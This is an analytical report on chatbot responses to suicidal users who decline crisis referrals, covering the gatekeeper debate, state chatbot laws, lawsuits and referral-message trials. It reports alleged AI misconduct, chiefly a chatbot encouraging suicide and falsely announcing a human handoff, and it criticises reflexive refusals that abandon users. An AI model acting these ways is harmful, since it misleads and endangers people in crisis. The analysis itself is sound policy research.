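Justice Kaufman agreed that the parents should lose but thought that the pastors had a duty, since they had claimed to be able to treat severe depression. He described it as a minimal duty to recognise the limits of their own competence and advise a suicidal person to seek professional care. This is a reasonable minimum for a chatbot too. Chatbots nearly always meet it in their first reply, by the measure Nepal and colleagues used, so it doesn't settle what they should do after the user rejects that advice.

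### Community helpers and the case for staying in the conversation

Gatekeeper training is designed for people in the pastors' position. It teaches teachers, clergy and others without clinical training to notice that someone is at risk and connect them with help. In one common version, Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR), the helper asks directly whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and has a plan, persuades them to accept help, and refers them to a suitable source. Saltz and Leibowicz report that someone they consulted asked whether chatbots might be "gatekeeper-equivalents" rather than emergency services.

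Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) develop this suggestion in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, arguing that some companies limit their own liability by designing chatbots to refuse risky topics or paste a standard hotline referral. They accept that this protects users from unreliable advice, but say it also denies support to people who have no one else to talk to. A teenager opening up for the first time may take a canned referral as a rejection and not try again.

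Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to behave like community helpers. The chatbot would ask directly about risk, keep talking before and during a referral, and work with the user to find a next step he would actually take, such as joining a peer-support group, getting help with housing, or practicing a crisis-line call. They quote an early writer on gatekeepers who was "against formal referral as a standard operating procedure" and wanted helpers to learn where troubled people in a community already go.

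Part of Kaveladze and colleagues' complaint is easy to support. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's policy for Gemini as of February 2026 was to send users at high risk of self-harm to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. They also reproduce a reply from one chatbot that consists of a refusal and a web address. Kaveladze and colleagues have less evidence for their claim about motive. They offer no internal documents, and a company might impose the same refusals because it fears giving bad advice. Their example of a question that chatbots wrongly refuse is a request for a painless way to die, which any responsible helper would decline to answer. Their criticism is fair when a chatbot declines and then won't talk about why the person asked.

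The comparison with gatekeepers also overstates what a chatbot can do. A teacher who refers a pupil to the school counsellor can walk him there and will probably see him again within days. A stateless assistant can do neither, and it may have no information about local services. Kaveladze and colleagues report no trial of a chatbot in this role.

Half of the paper's 14 authors worked for Microsoft during at least part of its preparation, and Microsoft Research supported the work. Microsoft makes the Copilot chatbot. Two other authors work for LivingWorks, a company that trains people in suicide prevention. The paper declares these ties, which matter most for its proposal that governments consider protecting developers from liability if the developers can show that their products follow agreed design guidelines. Microsoft could benefit directly from that protection, while a user harmed by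 a compliant product might have no claim. The case for asking a suicidal person questions does not depend on this proposal.

Whiteside takes the opposing view, that a chatbot should pass the person to a human as soon as the danger is acute. It should first find out whether the person is planning to act today or has thoughts that come and go. In an acute crisis it should offer to connect them with 988 and share a few ways to lower their stress while they are on the line. The greater the distress, the more firmly it should steer them towards other people. She distrusts long conversations because companies design chatbots to be agreeable and to hold attention. She has some support from OpenAI, which found that its own safeguards become less reliable as a conversation goes on, as Saltz and Leibowicz recount.

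The two sides agree on a good deal in practice. Both want the chatbot to connect users with other people, and Kaveladze and colleagues also want it to recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objects. They disagree about the man who says he will not call. Whiteside would have the chatbot keep redirecting him to people, while Kaveladze and colleagues would let him go on talking to it if he thinks it is the best help he has. Who is right depends largely on whether another 25 minutes with a chatbot makes him more or less likely to speak to a person afterwards, and neither side has data on that. Until someone does, it is sensible for the chatbot to keep talking to him but use the time to try to get him to someone else. An immediate handover isn't possible if the product has no live channel or the user refuses to use it.

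### Honesty about what happens next

Kaveladze and colleagues list openness about limitations and privacy practices as a principle for chatbots, which includes telling users that trained people are more reliable. This rules out several things a stateless assistant might naturally say to someone in distress. It should not promise to check in tomorrow or remember the conversation. It also should not say that it is getting someone to help, or that it will stay with the user, unless the product can make this true.

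Whiteside's suggested wording for an acute crisis includes "I can connect you with 988", which is honest only if the product has a live channel. If the chatbot can only display the number, the user may wait for a counsellor whom nobody has contacted. The chatbot should instead say that it cannot place the call, and that the user can call or text 988 directly while keeping the chat open.

Honesty is the only duty that an assistant can never be excused from for lack of ability, because it can always refrain from making a promise. Honesty also matters more in a crisis, because a person who believes that help is coming has less reason to look for it. Section 323 covers this kind of reliance.

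The operator has to give the language model information about what the surrounding product can do, because the conversation alone doesn't provide it. Without that information, the model may promise too much or wrongly deny that help is available. Mistakes about privacy can be just as serious. A chatbot that tells the user "this stays between us" misleads him if the operator's staff may read the conversation or alert someone he has named.

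Talk of limits may sound like rejection. Whiteside proposes that the chatbot repeat that it is a machine every time suicidal thoughts come up. A user who has heard this five times may conclude that the chatbot wants to get rid of him, though some people do need reminding after months of talking to a character with a name. It seems better to state a limit when it affects what the user should do next, and to pair it with something useful. For example, before the chat ends, the chatbot can explain that it won't be able to check on him tomorrow and ask who could.

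### Refusals, tracing and telling other people

Adults are generally free to refuse help, and a chatbot that answers every message with the same phone number ignores their refusal. But Whiteside describes a suicidal crisis as an altered state in which a person's attention narrows to escaping the pain and they may make permanent decisions they would never otherwise make. A refusal at such a moment may not reflect what the person will want in a few hours.

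That is a good reason to raise the subject again later, particularly if the danger grows, but not to ignore what he said. Someone who turns down a hotline may accept another kind of help if asked. The same reasoning applies to people who try to rule out referrals in advance. Whiteside describes scripts that suicidal people share online, which instruct a chatbot to act as a therapist and never suggest professionals. A chatbot can partly honour such a request by not nagging, but it should not agree to stay silent about outside help if the user's life is in danger.

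Tracing users or alerting others without the users' agreement intrudes on them much more than asking twice. In *Nally*, the California Supreme Court cited an earlier decision that even licensed professionals had no duty to tell third parties about an outpatient's suicidal tendencies. The duty to warn established in *Tarasoff* concerned a patient who threatened somebody else. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its policy of not referring self-harm cases to police, which it justified by the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations. Saltz and Leibowicz add that chatbots generally lack the safeguards that US law gives to medical records.

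Suicide is also hard to predict. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. An operator that secretly alerted the families of all hundred would therefore break the confidence of at least 96 people who were not going to die by suicide in that period. An alert might still help some of them, by preventing a non-fatal attempt or bringing a lonely person company. Others might face an angry parent or the police, and might never confide in anyone again.

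Asking for the user's consent avoids most of this conflict. Under the counsellors' draft code, counsellors explore involving family, friends or religious leaders if the client agrees, and a chatbot can do the same by asking the user who he would want told. If someone has already taken an overdose and refuses to call anyone, a stateless assistant can only urge him, as plainly as possible, to call emergency services or wake someone nearby.

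### After the second refusal

Suppose the man in Ohio has turned down 988 once because he would rather keep typing. The chatbot asks what puts him off, and he says he is afraid the police will come. It explains when counsellors send responders, and he still says no. The chatbot can meet all of the following duties before he closes the app.

- Find out how urgent the danger is. If it has not yet done so, the chatbot should ask whether he is thinking of killing himself tonight and whether he has already done anything to hurt himself. His answers decide how hard it should press.
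- Accept the refusal without ending the conversation. It should tell him that it won't keep repeating the number and that he can still use it whenever he likes.
- Look for another person. He may be willing to text his sister, wake a housemate or book a doctor's appointment for the morning, and the chatbot can help him write the message while he is there to send it.
- Make him no worse off. The chatbot must not give him information about methods, agree that his situation is hopeless, or encourage him to keep the crisis secret from people who could help.
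- Be truthful about itself. It should say that a trained person would be more reliable, and that it cannot call him, see whether he is safe or check on him tomorrow.
- Leave him with something he can use alone. A short safety plan, with the 988 number in it and a way to put distance between himself and anything he might use, will still be on his phone after the chat has gone.
- Raise outside help again if the danger changes. If he writes at 2:20 that he has decided to act tonight, the two refusals no longer settle the matter, and the chatbot should urge him to call 988 or 911 or to go and wake someone. If he has already hurt himself, it should tell him to call 911 at once.

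## What statutes and lawsuits ask of operators

The new American chatbot laws spell out only two duties that a chatbot can meet before a user in crisis closes the app. It must refer the user to a crisis service, and it must not encourage self-harm. Most of these laws don't specify what should happen if the user declines the referral. Plaintiffs suing operators claim that more is required, but so far these claims are only allegations.

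### California's companion chatbot law

The most influential of these laws is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025), which took effect in January 2026 and which several other states have used as a model. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's "social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. It exempts customer service bots, video game characters that cannot discuss mental health, and voice-activated speakers that don't form lasting relationships.

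The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how its operator advertises it. *The Rest of the West*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of three states' laws, therefore concludes that the definition could cover general-purpose chatbots. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), notes the opposite concern, that mainstream operators may qualify for the exemptions.

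Whether New York's and Oregon's laws cover a chatbot depends on what it does, such as whether it retains information about a user across sessions. A stateless assistant might therefore fall outside the duty to refer, although its users are the least likely to hear from anyone the next day.

Under SB 243, an operator may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must include a notification that refers anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must publish the details of the protocol and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". A banner with the 988 number appears to satisfy the notification requirement, so the law requires signposting but not a warm handoff or follow-up.

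From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data. They must report how many referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year, but they don't have to report how many people saw them or whether anyone called. They must describe their protocols, including any that "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". A cautious operator could read that phrase as encouragement to refuse to discuss the subject at all.

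An earlier version of the California bill would have required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and to undergo regular independent audits, but lawmakers dropped both requirements. Without that count, the public cannot tell how often an operator detected suicidal thoughts but failed to show a referral notice.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. This gives operators a reason to make sure the notice appears, but no similar reason to make it useful.

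### What other states added

New York's law took effect two months before California's. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts. The only response the section specifies is a notification that refers the user to crisis services, though "address" could mean much more. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

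*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted 11 states with chatbot laws in June 2026, and JCOTS counted 16 by the end of July. *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (MultiState, 2026) found that every companion chatbot law enacted by midyear required operators to refer suicidal users to crisis resources.

Of the three West Coast states, only Oregon has a law for all users that deals with someone who has already received a referral. An early draft, the Oregon Legislature's *A-Eng. SB 1546*, required the chatbot to keep responding with the 988 number and link until the user stopped expressing suicidal thoughts. Under that rule, if the man in the example lived in Portland, he would have received the number again each time he returned to the subject during his 25 minutes.

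The final text of the Oregon law, which takes effect in January 2027, is much better. The first response must still include the 988 contact details and a link, or those of a youth line if the user is under 25. If the user continues to express suicidal thoughts, the law also requires "additional intervention", which the operator must design using clinical best practices and expertise. This could include asking why the user is reluctant to call, or helping them write to a sister. But the law doesn't define the term, and the Future of Privacy Forum points out that it is unclear whether operators must go beyond providing resources.

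Supporters have described the Oregon law as requiring more than its wording does. *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*, published by Lines for Life, a crisis-line operator that campaigned for the law, describes it as requiring platforms to "immediately connect users in crisis to resources", but a link to 988 satisfies the law's requirement for the first response.

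Washington's law, also due to take effect in January 2027, allows "automated or human-mediated responses" (quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown, 2026), so operators may involve staff but don't have to. They must publish their protocol and information about the previous year's crisis referral notifications.

Washington also restricts prompts that urge minors to return for emotional support or companionship. The rule aims to prevent dependence, but it could make operators nervous about follow-up contact. Telling a teenager to come back and talk to the chatbot looks risky, while asking whether she reached her school counsellor and linking to human help fits the purpose of the law better.

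### Children at imminent risk

California went further for minors in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Its main duties begin in July 2027. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the statute is less strict than that.

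The full text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators to give every suicidal child a clear referral. If an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat, it must also do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided that this doesn't risk serious harm to the child, and tell the child that it is doing so. Or it can give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent helpline, including through the child's own device.

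A button that dials 988 would probably satisfy the second option, although a 15-year-old would still make the call alone. An operator that provides the button need not tell her parents unless it learns that she has died or seriously harmed herself based on her conversations with the chatbot. It must then notify a parent if practicable.

Some of the law's other protections make continuity harder. Unless a parent changes the settings, operators must turn off push notifications and memory between conversations. The memory rule has an exception for information necessary to ensure the child's safety, so an operator could keep a record that a child disclosed suicidal thoughts. The notification rule has no such exception, which rules out the simplest way to check on a child the next morning. The default one-hour session limit has no exception for a child in crisis either.

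The table compares what these five laws require after a user expresses suicidal thoughts.

| Law | Referral | Live connection | Follow-up contact | Proof that the referral worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Yes | No | No | No; operators count notifications |
| New York | Yes | No | No | No |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Yes, with a link to 988 or a youth line | Not specified; "additional intervention" if suicidal thoughts continue | Not specified | No |
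| Washington HB 2225 | Yes | No; staff may respond | No | No; operators publish referral information |
| California SB 1119 (under 18) | Yes | One of two options at imminent risk; a dialling button probably suffices | No | No; later audits must describe tests of safety measures |

The audits under Adam's Law come closest to requiring evidence of results. Starting in 2029, independent auditors must describe how an operator tested whether its measures to reduce harm worked. An operator could try to meet this requirement by showing that the button appears when it should, without finding out whether any child reached a counsellor. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

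### Bills that would have brought in other people

Another California proposal, the PAUSE Act, would have required human review in some cases. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services as the sponsor. Under the amended version in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), the chatbot would give a warning and the 988 details after a user's first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others. After a second such statement within 72 hours, it would have to stop the conversation until an employee or agent of the operator had reviewed the case and decided what to do.

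The bill set no deadline for that review, although its first version had limited the pause to 20 minutes. A man who had refused 988 and then repeated that he wanted to die could have been left with a screen showing the same number and nobody to answer him. The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate, where its author cancelled three hearings in June 2026.

Virginia's SB 796, which also did not pass, would have required operators to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours when a user showed signs of a mental health crisis. A day is far too long for someone who has taken an overdose, and the rule could also send responders to the home of someone with passing suicidal thoughts when a 988 counsellor would have made a safety plan.

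Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. The KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to give minors crisis resources, had advanced furthest, having passed the House. The SAFE BOTs Act would require a protocol for referring minors to crisis hotlines, but would also stop states from legislating on the same matters, which could displace stronger rules such as California's. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, but does not specifically require them to refer a suicidal user to a crisis service.

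### The Raine and Shamblin cases

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denies liability. According to AI Human Story's *Lawsuits Are Piling Up. 900 Million Users*, the company argued in court filings that his struggles began before he used ChatGPT and that he had broken its terms of use. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

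The two figures can both be right. If they are, the product detected signs of danger hundreds of times and repeatedly recommended help, but nobody outside the conversation learned of it. The number of referrals is relevant to whether OpenAI ignored the danger, but a court can learn very little from it about whether the hundredth referral was any more likely to work than the first.

The other case concerns Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide in mid-2025 after what his parents describe as a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI designed it to stay engaged with suicidal users rather than refuse or disengage. They also allege that ChatGPT displayed a "handoff to a human" message when no human was taking over. When the suit became public, OpenAI said it was reviewing the details.

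The claim about the message is narrower than the claim about encouragement and may be easier to prove. The chat logs should show what ChatGPT wrote, and OpenAI's records should show whether any employee or counsellor joined. A jury could find the message false without a theory of what causes suicide. To hold OpenAI liable for the death, though, the parents would still have to connect the message to it, for instance by showing that their son waited for someone instead of contacting a friend. The common-law rule about beginning to help covers that kind of reliance.

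None of the five statutes in the table specifically bans a false promise of a human handoff. SB 243 might still cover one, because it requires a clear notice whenever a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. If a chatbot says a person is taking over and then keeps writing, some users will surely believe they are now talking to that person. But the law took effect only after Shamblin's death.

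Both complaints are one side's account, and the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which passages to quote. If the full logs confirm the quotations, they can show that a product is capable of a certain failure, but not how common it is, since people who were helped have no reason to sue. They also can't show what either young man would have done without a chatbot. The Shamblin family's case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in California state court, according to Tech Justice Law, which represents the family. No court seems to have ruled yet on the central claims in either case.

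### Whether liability makes referrals worse

Some critics think these laws and lawsuits will make chatbots less helpful. Miers and Yeh make this case in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, an April 2026 opinion piece in the online publication Transformer. They argue that no operator can prevent every suicide. If a court may later blame an operator for any conversation that preceded a death, its safest policy is to push the 988 hotline whether or not the user mentioned suicide, or to cut the conversation off. They say such responses can deepen shame in people who already know about the hotline and came looking for something else. They also expect operators to invest less in better ways of detecting and responding to distress, since each new attempt creates legal risk.

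Miers and Yeh want lawmakers to consider liability shields similar to Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from most claims over what their users post. They also propose funding the development of better models.

California's SB 243 requires operators to have a suicide protocol, but an operator that has one can let its chatbot discuss depression for hours. A person suing under the law must show an injury that resulted from a violation, and a user's death is not in itself a violation. The paper's account of the law is too harsh. It says that the law makes operators without a suicide protocol halt conversations about mental health, and that regulation of this kind rests on a duty to prevent suicide.

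Still, the incentive they describe is real. Under SB 243, a missing notification can lead to a lawsuit, while an unnecessary one has almost no consequences for the operator. Compliance doesn't protect the operator from other claims, because the statute leaves all other legal duties in place. The Shamblin complaint also alleges that continued engagement is a design defect. An operator's lawyers could reasonably conclude from it that the chatbot should give the number and stop.

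Operators' actions so far only partly fit the argument. In April 2026, while facing lawsuits over its Gemini chatbot, Google announced an interface that directs users to a hotline when a conversation suggests a suicidal crisis, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Mental Health Tools to Gemini Chatbot After Lawsuit* (2026). Miers and Yeh would predict this kind of added signposting. But OpenAI, also facing lawsuits, introduced safety summaries and Trusted Contact the same year, and both do more than provide a phone number. The timing doesn't prove that lawsuits caused any of these changes.

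Chatbots were also giving blunt referrals before New York's or California's law took effect. In August 2025, the physician Ateev Mehrotra told Fortune (2025) that chatbots mostly responded to suicidal thoughts by putting the problem "right back on the person". Operators chose this response when they faced much less legal pressure, so reducing the pressure would not necessarily make them abandon it. JCOTS similarly found that social media companies' voluntary commitments had largely failed to address harms.

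Another problem with a broad liability shield is that it could protect an operator whose chatbot falsely told a suicidal man that a human was coming, as well as one whose chatbot kept him talking in good faith. Lawmakers could instead protect operators that continue a supportive conversation after a referral, while leaving them liable for encouraging suicide or lying about a handoff. That would remove much of the reason for operators to end conversations with users after a referral.

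## Randomised trials of referral messages

The simplest "additional intervention", a term Oregon leaves undefined, could be a change to the words on the screen. Psychologists have tried this with barrier reduction interventions, short messages that ask what keeps a person from using a service and then address that concern. In one randomised trial, people offered such messages were more likely to report using a crisis service, but in another they were no more likely to click through to a helpline.

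Everyone in both trials received some kind of referral, so the trials can show whether one referral works better than another, but not whether displaying a hotline number works better than displaying nothing. The evidence on that question, including studies of search engine notices, is mostly observational.

### The Koko trial

Koko is an app where people post about something stressful and other users help them see it differently. Most of its users in 2017 were teenagers or young adults, and it had no counsellors. In August and September of that year, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app (*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, 2019). The versions differed only in what happened after a user posted something that looked like a crisis, so most users never saw the difference.

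Software screened each post, and three trained moderators reviewed the uncertain cases. Together they flagged 1,580 users as possibly at risk of serious, imminent physical harm from themselves or from someone else's abuse. About a third of these users said they were not in crisis, because the software had misclassified their posts or because they had been writing about another person. Jaroszewski and colleagues kept them in the analysis, reasoning that someone who fears the police has a motive to deny a crisis.

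All flagged users saw a list of crisis services chosen for their country and problem. The control group then went back to using the app. In the other group, a scripted bot called KokoBot asked users, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" If they answered "very likely", the bot took no further action. Otherwise, it showed them a menu of five reasons for not using the services, and they could tap one to read a reply of a few sentences.

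Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the services. The rest could explore more than one reason why not. The most common was "I just want to chat" (53.1%), much like the man in Ohio who turned down 988 because he would rather keep talking. In addition, 42.5% did not want the police called, 30.7% felt their thoughts were too intense, 19.7% did not trust professionals, and 13.7% had no phone.

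Five hours later, Koko asked both groups, "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?" Only 652 people (41.3%) replied. Of those who replied, 48.9% in the barrier-message group said yes, compared with 39.8% in the control group. If the messages made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

Jaroszewski and colleagues also calculated the result for all 1,580 people, counting everyone who did not reply as not having used a service. On this count, 20.5% of the barrier-message group used a service, compared with 16.1% of the other group, or one extra person for every 23 assigned to the barrier message. The paper reports a relative risk of 1.20, but these percentages give about 1.27, which does not change the conclusion. The ratio was 1.23 among people who replied, and it is a little higher for the whole sample because slightly more of the barrier-message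 group replied.

Both calculations rely on self-reports, and there are signs that some users over-reported using a crisis service. Of the users who had told Koko that it misread their post, 40.7% later reported using one. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some had denied a real crisis, but it could also mean that people counted opening a link as trying a service. In both groups, the data do not identify the service for about four in ten of those who said they had used one. Users who had just told KokoBot how likely they were to use the list may also have felt more pressure to say that they had. High-risk users were slightly less likely to reply, and a modest difference between the non-responders in the two groups could erase or enlarge the effect.

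The trial also can't show which part of the intervention worked. KokoBot didn't ask the control group how likely they were to use the services, and that question alone may prompt some people to act. Neither the type of reason that users explored nor the number of reasons predicted whether they used a service, although the subgroups were small.

We can still roughly estimate the effect on reluctant users, who matter most here. In the barrier-message group, 43.3% of them reported using a service. If the control group had the same share of willing users, and they used services at the same rate as those in the barrier-message group, then about 32% of the control group's reluctant users used one. An 11-point difference would be useful if it is real, but the estimate depends on those assumptions and on self-reported use.

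The study calls for some extra caution, partly because Morris co-founded Koko, a company that sells safety services to social networks. According to a copy published by Syfrah, the registry entry is also dated August 2018, about a year after the trial ran, so readers can't use it to confirm that the researchers chose their main outcome in advance.

An operator copying the messages would need to update them. Koko told users who feared the police that active rescues happen in less than 1% of cases. In Drapeau's later figures for the US network, dispatch was more than twice as common overall, and far more common when counsellors judged the risk to be imminent. Koko's figure matches only dispatches made without the caller's consent, averaged over all callers. A person who calls because of that reassurance while planning to attempt suicide that night could feel deceived if the police arrive.

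### The Dutch helpline trial

113 Suicide Prevention, the Dutch national helpline, has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 3,800 people complete it each month. About 70% score as having severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, 2024) reports a randomised trial, run in late 2022, of 1,222 test-takers who had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. The website asked everyone to pick one reason they might not want to talk to a counsellor. The control group then read the helpline's usual general advice. The other group read a reply to the reason they had chosen, with a quotation from someone who had sought help, two from counsellors, and a note that the helpline, 113, receives about 450 requests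 for help a day. At the end, everyone had to click either "exit" or "helpline".

Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read a tailored reply chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who read the general advice. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The tailored replies also did not clearly help men or people aged 40 to 70, two groups Van der Burgt had particularly hoped to reach.

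The replies did change how likely people said they were to contact the helpline. Both groups started at an average of about 2.4 on a five-point scale. Afterwards the average was 2.78 with a tailored reply and 2.55 with general advice. People who got the tailored reply were also slightly more satisfied with the self-test.

Of the people randomised, 36.8% left before the end. The rate was 40% in the tailored group and 34% in the control group, perhaps because the tailored group had more to read. When Van der Burgt filled in the missing answers statistically, the result for clicks stayed the same.

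A click on the helpline button is firmer evidence than a statement of intent, but it does not show that the person spoke to a counsellor. Some people who clicked may have left before a counsellor answered, and some who chose "exit" may have phoned the next day. Van der Burgt could not check this because the helpline is anonymous.

### Why the two results may differ

The most obvious difference is that Koko asked people what they had done, while 113's Dutch trial recorded whether they clicked. The Dutch trial also asked the same people how likely they were to call, and the tailored replies raised that stated likelihood without increasing clicks. Some of Koko's nine-point gap could likewise be an effect on what people said, if the messages left them more favourable to crisis services and so more inclined to say they had tried one. Timing could also explain part of the difference. Koko's users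 typically replied about 11 hours after seeing the list, so they had time to change their minds, while the Dutch trial gave people a few minutes.

The control groups also differed. Koko's got a list of services and no questions, while 113's, like the intervention group, had to consider why they did not want to talk to a counsellor. If being asked is what helps, both Dutch groups got that benefit, and the trial tested only whether a tailored reply adds to it. About a third of both groups clicked through to the helpline, far more than the usual share of test-takers who visit the contact page. That fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, since the participants had volunteered for a study and had to press one of two buttons, and the trial had no group that skipped the question.

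The reasons people gave for not seeking help may also matter. Some Koko users had avoided crisis services because they believed they were not in danger and could handle things themselves. Jaroszewski and colleagues deliberately left this reason off their menu because they could not know whether the user was mistaken, and contradicting the user might have seemed dismissive. In the Dutch trial, a similar reason, "I don't think that my problems are serious enough", was the most common, chosen by 27% of those who finished. Fear of the police was not on the Dutch list. A fact can correct a mistaken belief about police visits, but it is much harder to persuade someone in three sentences that his problems are serious enough to seek help.

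A small benefit would fit both trials, but an effect as large as Koko's central estimate looks unlikely in the Dutch setting. The odds of reporting service use were about 1.45 times as high in Koko's barrier-message group, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.06 to 1.97. The Dutch interval for clicks runs from 0.64 to 1.18.

The trials inform different decisions for a chatbot operator. Koko's comparison is closer to the choice between repeating a phone number and asking what stops the person from calling. That choice matters because the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested rarely asked. The Dutch comparison is about how much work to put into the reply once the chatbot has asked. The trials give less support to polishing the reply to each barrier, but asking looks worth doing because it takes one sentence and neither trial found that it drove people away from services.

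### A short exercise and a set of videos

Many social media platforms automatically show a hotline when a young person searches for or posts a word such as "suicide". In *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised test of a different approach, a single-session intervention that people can complete in one sitting, embedded in social media. They wanted to know whether it might do more for both hope and help-seeking. Hope is worth measuring separately because some people will never call a hotline but still need to get through a crisis. However, someone can feel more hopeful without having spoken to anyone, so an increase in hope doesn't show an increase in uptake.

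That trial also caused an ethical dispute. Motherboard, the technology site of the magazine Vice, reported that Koko had run it as "nonhuman subjects research", a label that can exempt a study from the usual consent rules. Experts criticised this, and Koko's founder defended it. In the 2017 trial, users had accepted terms and conditions that allowed research on their posts, but Jaroszewski and colleagues asked how far people should be told that an app is experimenting on them. Operators face the same question whenever they compare two versions of a crisis message. The Dutch trial shows that asking for consent is feasible. Van der Burgt obtained informed consent and still recruited 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts in about two months, although volunteers may differ from everyone else who takes the test.

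A trial in Australia could help explain the gap between words and clicks. Han, Slade and colleagues (2024), in *A web-based video messaging intervention for suicide prevention in men*, set out a plan to show one of five two-minute videos to 380 men who had had suicidal thoughts but no recent professional help. In three of the videos, an actor talks about a common reason for staying away:

- the belief that seeking help is weak;
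- the belief that a man should solve his problems alone;
- a bad experience with a service in the past.

The other two videos give general encouragement or suicide statistics. The men then see links to four support services. Han and colleagues planned to record who clicks, ask a week later who used a service, and collect usage data from the services themselves. Comparing each man's clicks with his later report would show how often the two agree. With only 76 men per video, the trial could easily miss a modest effect.

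Recruitment began in July 2023, but no results seem to have been published. The trial is not among the 17 articles in *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* (Shi, Sutori and colleagues, 2026), a review of publications up to the end of 2025. 113 has been planning its own test of video messages.

### Attitudes change more readily than behaviour

The Dutch pattern, in which people say they are more likely to seek help but do not act differently, also appears in a larger body of research on programmes that encourage people to seek help for mental health problems. Most of these programmes use lessons, websites or films. Gulliver, Griffiths and colleagues (2012) reviewed the early trials in *A systematic review of help-seeking interventions for depression, anxiety and general psychological distress*. According to *Interventions to improve children's access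 to mental health care*, the review found that teaching people about mental health improved their attitudes to seeking help but not their behaviour. A later review by Xu and colleagues found that programmes aimed at people who had a mental health problem, or were at risk of one, increased their use of professional help, while programmes for the general public did not.

The most recent large review is Bora, Biswal and colleagues (2026), *Interventions to improve mental health help-seeking attitudes, intentions and behaviors*, which covers 54 randomised trials published after 2016. The table also includes Shi and colleagues' review of programmes for men and two meta-analyses of research on young people, *Interventions to Reduce Mental Health Stigma in Young People* (2025) and *The effect of web-based educational interventions on mental health literacy, stigma and help-seeking* (2023).

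| Review | Attitudes | Intentions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bora and colleagues, all ages | Improved in 10 of 12 trials | Improved in 17 of 26 trials | Improved in 16 of 29 trials |
| *Interventions to Reduce Mental Health Stigma in Young People* | Up by 0.18 standard deviations | Up by 0.14 standard deviations | Odds of seeking professional help about doubled, in only two trials |
| *The effect of web-based educational interventions*, young people | No clear change (pooled with intentions) | No clear change (pooled with attitudes) | Not covered |
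| Shi and colleagues, men | No improvement | Mixed | Mixed |

Bora and colleagues' counts fall steadily from attitudes to behaviour, and they conclude that turning better intentions into action "remains a challenge". The counts are crude because a trial with a tiny but statistically significant effect counts the same as one with a large effect. Bora and colleagues did not calculate an average effect because the trials differed too much in what they measured and when.

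The pattern is less clear in the other reviews. Among young people, the best estimate for behaviour is larger than those for attitudes and intentions, but it comes from only two trials. Behaviour looks hard to change partly because researchers have seldom measured it. *Effect of medical school initiatives on help seeking for mental health problems*, a 2026 review of programmes for medical students, found nine studies that assessed attitudes, one of which also assessed behaviour, and two that looked at use of services.

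Some programmes had large effects on behaviour. In a trial of 12,909 high school students that Bora and colleagues describe, the school screened everyone and linked those who screened positive directly to a recommended service. About four times as many students started using services as a result. In India, a single classroom session led by a lay counsellor greatly increased referrals to school counselling. In both cases, the students had a service within reach and the school provided the route to it, whereas a hotline message gives users a number and they have to make contact themselves.

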